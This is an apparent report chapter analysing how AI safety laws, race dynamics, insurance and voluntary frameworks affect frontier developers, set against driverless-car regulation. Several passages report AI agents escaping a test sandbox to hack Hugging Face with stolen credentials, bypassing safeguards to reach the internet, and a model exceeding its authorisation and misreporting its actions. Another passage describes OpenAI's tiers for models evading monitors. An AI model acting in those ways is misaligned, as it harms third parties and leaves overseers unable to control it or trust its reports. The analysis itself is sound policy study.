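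Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins and avoids disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much it minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities. The leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only if it chooses a level of safety below *s* − *D*, so it compares two outcomes:

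- If it overtakes the leader, it wins with safety just below *s* − *D*, which is also its chance of success and therefore what it can expect to gain.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).

The follower stays behind as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. If the leader took more precautions than that, the follower would cut its own precautions to overtake it.

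With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* were 0.5, the leader could maintain 0.6 and the risk could fall to 40%. But *D*/*e* is only the leader's maximum safety level, and when *e* is below 1, a follower that has already cut its precautions very far can force the leader below it. When *e* is 1, the race has only one stable outcome, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead.

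In this model, the teams take too few precautions even though the winner suffers fully from any disaster it causes. The result therefore doesn't depend on uncompensated harm to outsiders, which Abiri's argument partly relies on.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a law, but one is easy to add. Suppose a rule sets a minimum level of safety and every team it covers obeys. With the same lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the results are:

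| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for both teams | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader only | Follower | 0.2 | 80% |
| Minimum of 0.8 for the leader only | Follower | 0.5 | 50% |

When the rule covers both teams, the follower cannot go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.8 and still win. When it covers only the leader, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.2, which is 0.3 below the leader's minimum. People who worry about losing a lead to China have this second outcome in mind.

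A strict one-sided rule is safer than a moderate one. If the leader must choose at least 0.8, the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.5, so it has no reason to cut safety further. In general, a one-sided minimum *m* above *D* produces a risk of 1 − (*m* − *D*). In this example, a one-sided rule adds to the danger only if its minimum is between 0.3 and 0.6. The worst minimum is just above 0.3, because it slows the leader just enough to lose to a team that takes almost no precautions.

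In the model, a company can also sincerely ask for a law while refusing to take the same steps alone. Requiring a minimum of 0.5 from both teams raises the leader's chance of success from 30% to 80%, but the leader loses if the minimum applies only to it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Under the model's assumptions, a company that stopped its own work could not make its competitors do the same. It is still reasonable to suspect self-interest, because a common rule helps the leader most.

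In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more competitors make the race more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's abilities. If those abilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, the average risk of catastrophe is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the risk falls to 50%. A disclosure rule that reveals how capable a company's models are could therefore intensify a race, though developers already advertise their test results.

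The model has a single winner, but in practice several developers now reach similar abilities within months of one another, so the safety of the second and third matters too. Teams in the model choose their level of safety once, and every precaution slows them down, although in practice some safety work makes a product more useful. The model also has no customers, employees or courts to punish a careless team. Nobody has measured what a safety level of 0.3 would mean for a real company, so the percentages show only the direction of a rule's effect.

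### What customers and insurers would pay for

Customers are one reason a real developer might be more careful than a team in the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing companies. In the paper's example, the companies are travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model.

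The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can then add their own safety training and compete for customers. In the basic version, the developer pays nothing when the chatbot makes a mistake, but it still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and lets the developer charge more.

Tsoy found that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its work. For instance, if training would save the agencies $10 million and the developer could charge them half of that in fees, it would not spend more than $5 million. A legal minimum raised investment in safety whether it applied to the developer or to the agencies. A strict minimum also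 reduced profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one developer and one customer, weak safety regulation backfired and lowered investment. Tsoy did not find this effect once he included competition and bargaining. Whether a weak rule backfires in theory thus depends on market details that economists have to assume.

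Tsoy restricts his analysis to common, lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. This exclusion matters because a travel agency pays to stop its chatbot from misleading customers but gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen. Market pressure should therefore produce reliable products more readily than protection against misuse by other people.

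Insurance could in principle fill this gap. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to demand precautions, but insurance also creates moral hazard because the insured company no longer bears the full loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's demands outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers can monitor companies, make them pay part of any loss, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover those that don't follow certain practices. In other industries, some insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation, while others have charged too little in order to win business, or have encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

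Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, because the market gives companies too little reason to prevent them. He sees several reasons for this among frontier developers, including competition for market share, overconfident founders, and potential damages greater than a company's assets. He doubts a suitable insurer will emerge on its own, so he proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. The law would bar each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

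Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. His conclusion still weakens the case for using insurance instead of safety rules, because the insurance he proposes depends on a legal mandate. The insurer would also have to set premiums without any record of past AI catastrophes.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when no frontier AI law was in force. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause training and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and eleven other companies now have one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research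 institute.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- **Ambiguous tests.** The company could often not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
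- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost of acting alone.** Some safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The company now divides its old commitments into measures that it will take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry.

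| | Earlier policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards cannot keep risk acceptable | Implied pause in training and release | No implied pause |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | Commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that could automate an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
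| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second broadened the exception. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts with lighter safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

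Anthropic's policy still requires the company to keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the company promised a significant effort to match any more effective measure a competitor adopts at similar cost. The policy also requires it to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress, and outside experts review its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

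Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer reading. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. A promise to pause when a model crosses a threshold can also distort the tests, since it gives the company a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

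Their judgement is fair about the pause, which Anthropic never had to carry out under the old policy. But the policy did have an effect. Anthropic says the need to meet its own standard, which it activated in May 2025, led it to develop better classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content. The voluntary rule thus produced a real safeguard when the burden was moderate, and Anthropic withdrew the rule before it could impose a much greater burden.

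Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

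Those conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to cut its safeguards quietly. But staying more protective than a careless rival is a low standard, and it falls further whenever the rival becomes more careless. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until none would gain by cutting more. A law that only required OpenAI to follow its published framework would not prevent this, because relaxing a safeguard under the clause would count as following the framework.

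### Models that companies held back

Later in 2026 both companies took costly precautions that no law required. OpenAI acted first, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

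At the end of that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. They tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported its actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

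The cancellation is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable product because it failed a safety test. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk in general, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is also a bad product. OpenAI's customers therefore had a direct interest in the decision, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. A company might decide differently about a model that served its customers well but made it easier for a few of them to build a weapon.

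Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making that decision. OpenAI designed the evaluations, set the standard and interpreted the results, and no outside body could have overruled a decision to release the model. The cancellation did not hold the company back for long, since it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

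On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws that Amodei wants. He said its main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay.

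The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

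Six weeks is a long time in this competition, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei observed in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But delaying one training run by six weeks delays AI progress by less, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was a slight underestimate.

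That figure measures the time gained, not whether Anthropic used it well. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Outsiders will find this hard to judge. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public.

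Amodei also announced a longer restriction. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
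|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates from the AI Futures Project, and they are very uncertain. They also assume that developers keep to the waiting period for as long as progress is rapid, but Anthropic has called its own version an experiment. Lifland welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait. Olle Häggström, who has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

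### The dismissals at OpenAI

The public learns about most voluntary precautions from the company that takes them, so employees and outside evaluators are an important check. On 9 October 2026, less than two weeks after news of the cancelled release, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

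OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

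Outsiders can't easily reconcile the two accounts because the details of what the researchers shared are not public. A company has legitimate reasons to protect sensitive information, including anything that would help someone steal a model. But even if OpenAI was right about its policies, the case shows a weakness in voluntary oversight. The company being evaluated decides what its staff may tell the evaluator and can dismiss them if it thinks they have gone too far. Other employees may then share less than the rules allow, to be safe.

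In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic could send its evaluators away, because the arrangement is voluntary. Amodei argues that governments should require other companies to give evaluators the same access.

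### Competition, reputation and the threat of law

Competition explains the weakened policies better than any other cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both took their rivals' behaviour into account in their frameworks, and Anthropic gave the difficulty of acting alone as a reason for its change. The difference between two waiting periods is even stronger evidence. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be suitable if every developer had to wait, but his own company will wait only 14, a difference that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also noted. Part of the gap may reflect caution about an untested idea. Still, Amodei was judging the same risk in both cases, and he chose a period four to six times as long for a rule that would also bind his competitors.

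RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated why a worried company might keep developing AI. Its leaders might see an 80% chance of a good outcome if they build the most powerful AI first and a 60% chance if someone else does, so stopping alone would look like a mistake. But the leaders of every company can believe this about themselves, so all of them could keep going even though they cannot all be right.

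The race model nevertheless predicts less restraint than these companies have shown. OpenAI gave up a release and Anthropic delayed a training run, even though both had close competitors. The model allows for this if losing matters less to the companies than the worked example assumed, but their leaders' public statements suggest a simpler explanation, that recent incidents frightened them. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If such fear is the main cause, restraint may depend on small disasters coming before large ones.

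Reputation can push companies toward safety or away from it. Amodei argues that good practices spread because talented people prefer to work for responsible companies. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the rapid spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is consistent with it. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its training delay, according to Parekh, citing Reuters. The company had gone public only on 19 November, after raising a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A single day's price is weak evidence that investors accept such delays, and a six-week delay costs them little.

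Reputation gives a company less reason to be careful when it shares that reputation with others. Trout notes that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry. Careful companies would suffer too, so each company has less reason to protect the common reputation than the industry as a whole does. A company's reputation also depends on what the public can see. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes to its pace. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with companies using the time to install controls that still seemed to be missing.

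The threat of law is the hardest cause to isolate. Anthropic weakened its policy in February, when it saw little federal interest in safety, and the voluntary delays came later in the year, as lawmakers' interest grew. Lotz reported in November that calls for new restrictions were building and that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift. A company that expects regulation has reason to show that it can govern itself and to try to influence the law. Amodei did both in one essay, where he announced the delay and set out his principles for legislation. But the incidents that alarmed company leaders also alarmed politicians, so the timing cannot establish whether the incidents or the threat of law mattered more.

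No period since 2023 shows what developers would do if they expected never to face a safety law. The first frameworks appeared while governments were debating regulation, and by the time of the 2026 delays California's law and the EU's duties for frontier models were already in force. Neither required OpenAI to cancel a release or Anthropic to postpone a training run, but they may have made both companies more cautious. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, customers, employees and frightened executives would still restrain developers to some extent, but the prospect of a stricter law would restrain them much less than it does now.

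## What changed where AI rules were tightened or loosened

Nobody can measure how much the prospect of a stricter law restrains AI developers. Laws already in force are easier to study because researchers can compare what companies did before and after each took effect. The safety laws in California and the EU allow a rough comparison, as does the US government's return to controlling model releases after repealing its main rules. Driverless cars offer better data because states regulate the same cars differently and companies must report crashes.

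### Frameworks written for the law

AI companies had safety frameworks before laws required them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind that all predated Governor Newsom's signing of California's SB 53.

SB 53 led companies to write a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, as well as how Anthropic secures model weights and responds to accidents. Anthropic wrote that much of it reflected "an evolution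 of practices we've followed for years". Similarly, it had said it expected the framework required by the EU's code of practice to build on its existing policy.

OpenAI also wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its legal framework in California and as the public summary of the longer framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI still uses its voluntary Preparedness Framework alongside it.

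Some of the content does seem to be new. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The legal document adds harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control, both of which the EU code names. OpenAI defines three tiers for loss of control:

- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to.
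- **Tier 2:** it roughly matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement, and has set none for manipulation. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is acceptable. So the EU code probably made OpenAI write down how it thinks about loss of control, but nothing public shows that OpenAI has held back or changed a model because of the code.

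Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legal compliance framework also limits what the law can enforce. Anthropic argued in December that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it dropped the implied promise to pause training from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 did not prevent this, because Anthropic had named its compliance framework as its legal document and kept the scaling policy voluntary. Companies that face fines for breaking commitments in the legal document have a reason to put their most demanding ones in the voluntary policy.

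### How companies revised their promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification for the change, within 30 days. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether such duties make changes easier to see. He collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety policies and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of it.

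On the stricter of two standards, companies' explanations failed to identify 64% of material changes. On the looser standard, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment, they missed 30%. Companies left out weakened commitments more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%). Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

The share of changes that companies failed to identify was 60% in revisions before 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and 67% in later ones. That looks like failure, but the two groups contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later group, and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Two developers appear in both, and they moved in opposite directions:

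| Changes that the developer's explanation did not identify | Revision before 2026 | Revision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |

Another problem with treating this as a test of SB 53 is that Zhu mostly studied the developers' standing policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while the law's duty to justify changes applies to the framework the law requires them to publish. His results can't show whether companies obeyed the law, or whether it made them more or less open about their other promises. Language models also did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu.

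The legal documents are almost as hard to check. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders could read its account of the changes but not compare the texts. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most revisions to its voluntary policy, but not of the large one in February 2026.

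Comparing companies does not make the EU's effect any clearer. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, yet its 2026 revision added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu traced. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 bind Meta whether or not it signs the code, so any or none of the three could have influenced the revision.

### Breaches, incidents and enforcement

SB 53 has changed what can happen to a company accused of breaking its own safety policy. In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy. Soon afterwards it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which violated the policy, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The law was not yet in force, so xAI had no duty under it to follow the policy. In February 2026, after the law took effect, a watchdog group made a similar accusation against OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune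 (2026) reported that a violation could now cost the company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

A fine deters a company only if someone can detect the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

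Incident reporting had its first serious test in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours, the public broadcaster KQED reported. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own AI agent was responsible. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's systems.

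The incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the public learned of it only because the victim disclosed it and OpenAI chose to explain its part. Developers may have reported other incidents to California under the law, but nobody outside the government can count them yet. The state will start publishing anonymised totals in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

California then turned to its general legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that it made deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any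 profits from them. He also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

California could probably have brought these claims without SB 53, because public nuisance and deception were grounds for a lawsuit long before it passed. Disclosure laws may still help, because a prosecutor who alleges deception needs a public promise to compare with what the company did. The court has not ruled, and a victory for the state would be evidence about the strength of ordinary law as much as about AI safety rules.

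There is even less evidence from Europe, where the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

The evidence that the hack affected the rules is clearer than the evidence for the reverse. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that it was unusual for a company to ask for more regulation of itself. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both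 bills, told Pho that the narrower coverage had been a mistake.

People who favour disclosure can accept most of this. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a free-market think tank's study of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In their Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also treat SB 53 as a first step, and want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard the law's first year was disappointing, because regulators learned most from an incident the law didn't cover.

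### Federal control without published rules

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and promised light regulation, but seventeen months later his administration was intervening in individual model releases. *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, a June 2026 briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the launch and federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government also imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model.

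According to Constantin, executives at frontier developers told Politico that this was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Their industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign in the hope of less regulation. The complaint is self-interested, since a suspended product earns nothing, but it is plausible. Biden's order stated in advance which models it covered and what their developers had to report, and it did not let officials block a release. When officials decide on one model at a time, a company can't know what will satisfy them or whether its competitors will get the same treatment.

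Published accounts differ on whether Trump's order of 2 June was binding. Bhutia wrote in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* that it made it compulsory for the government to screen advanced models 30 days before release, while Defense One described the order as a request.

The companies share a dislike of improvised control but disagree about what should replace it. Bhutia reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who once favoured strict government oversight, had come to oppose approval before launch. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who compared AI models to aeroplanes, wanted mandatory testing and a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

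No public evidence shows that the interventions made releases safer. Suspending a model that can find and exploit software flaws keeps it away from attackers as long as nobody steals the weights, but it can also take the model away from defenders. On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion of Project Glasswing, through which organisations use its models to repair their own software. Developers were also already limiting access without being ordered to. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a small group about a week after Anthropic began its staged release of Mythos.

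Control over releases also did not prevent the Hugging Face hack, which happened about a month after these interventions. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by KQED, one of the models involved was more capable than any OpenAI had released. That model was still being tested, so a decision on its public release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

A published rule can also affect models that officials never examine, because developers prepare for requirements they know about. An unpublished decision has this effect only if other companies can guess the reasons for it. But an official with discretion can stop a dangerous model that falls below a compute threshold, or one whose abilities nobody foresaw when the law was written.

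The federal case complicates the claim that weakening a rule leaves developers less restrained. By mid-2026 the government was exercising more control over releases than it had under the order it repealed. By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was also stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The repeal should not be credited with causing this, since the new models' hacking abilities would have alarmed any administration. But officials would have had better information when they had to act if they had kept the old reporting duty.

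### Driverless cars under different rules

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the best evidence on accidents because they operate on public roads, crash often enough to produce useful statistics, and face different rules in different states. California requires permits for each stage from testing to paid rides. Arizona lets a company operate once it has certified that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if they fail. Texas required no state permit until legislators created one in 2025.

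These rules change how companies behave. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. When it began offering rides around San Francisco that summer, it put a human driver behind the wheel because it lacked California's permits for driverless service. Tesla used the same technology in both places but varied the precaution with the law. The permit rule had the effect legislators intended, but this does not establish that the California rides were safer.

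California can also withdraw permission. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors later gave up the business.

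On 11 November 2026 the state acted on much less, barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

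California restricted Waymo over near misses, but its AI law, SB 53, did not require a report when an AI agent broke into another company's servers. A regulator with permit powers can treat a small failure as a warning, which is what people who fear irreversible harm want from AI rules.

The same ban illustrates how a precaution can reduce safety. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that held on freeways, switching a trip from a Waymo car to a human driver would make an injury crash more than five times as likely. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and its cars drove most of those miles on city streets, so the figure is weak evidence of how they handle a closed freeway. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to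 Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Waymo's record is poor evidence about the effects of regulation, though it is good evidence about the company's technology. Waymo uses broadly the same cars and software everywhere, so a precaution it develops to satisfy California also protects passengers in Arizona. A lower crash rate in one state could also reflect wider roads or better weather rather than different rules. And after the Waymo ban and the Cruise suspension, the companies changed their operations even in states that had ordered nothing, which removed the difference between states that a researcher would want to measure.

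The record of crashes involving automated driving exists because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report them since 2021. The agency loosened this requirement in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driverless car's minor crash if the damage is below $1,000. For vehicles that only assist a human driver, companies no longer have to report a crash solely because a vehicle was towed.

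Exempting minor crashes from reporting can make cars look safer without affecting how they drive. If a fleet had 100 reportable crashes a month and 30 of them caused less than $1,000 of damage, exempting those 30 would cut its total to 70. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only crashes with injuries, as Waymo's analysis does, but they couldn't do this if the government stopped collecting reports. AI developers have never had a comparable duty to report ordinary failures, which is one reason nobody can calculate an accident rate for their models.

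### Short records and missing catastrophes

All of these records are short. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the federal government had been intervening in releases for about six months. Companies usually take longer than that to reorganise how they test and secure their products, so a small effect so far does not rule out a larger effect later.

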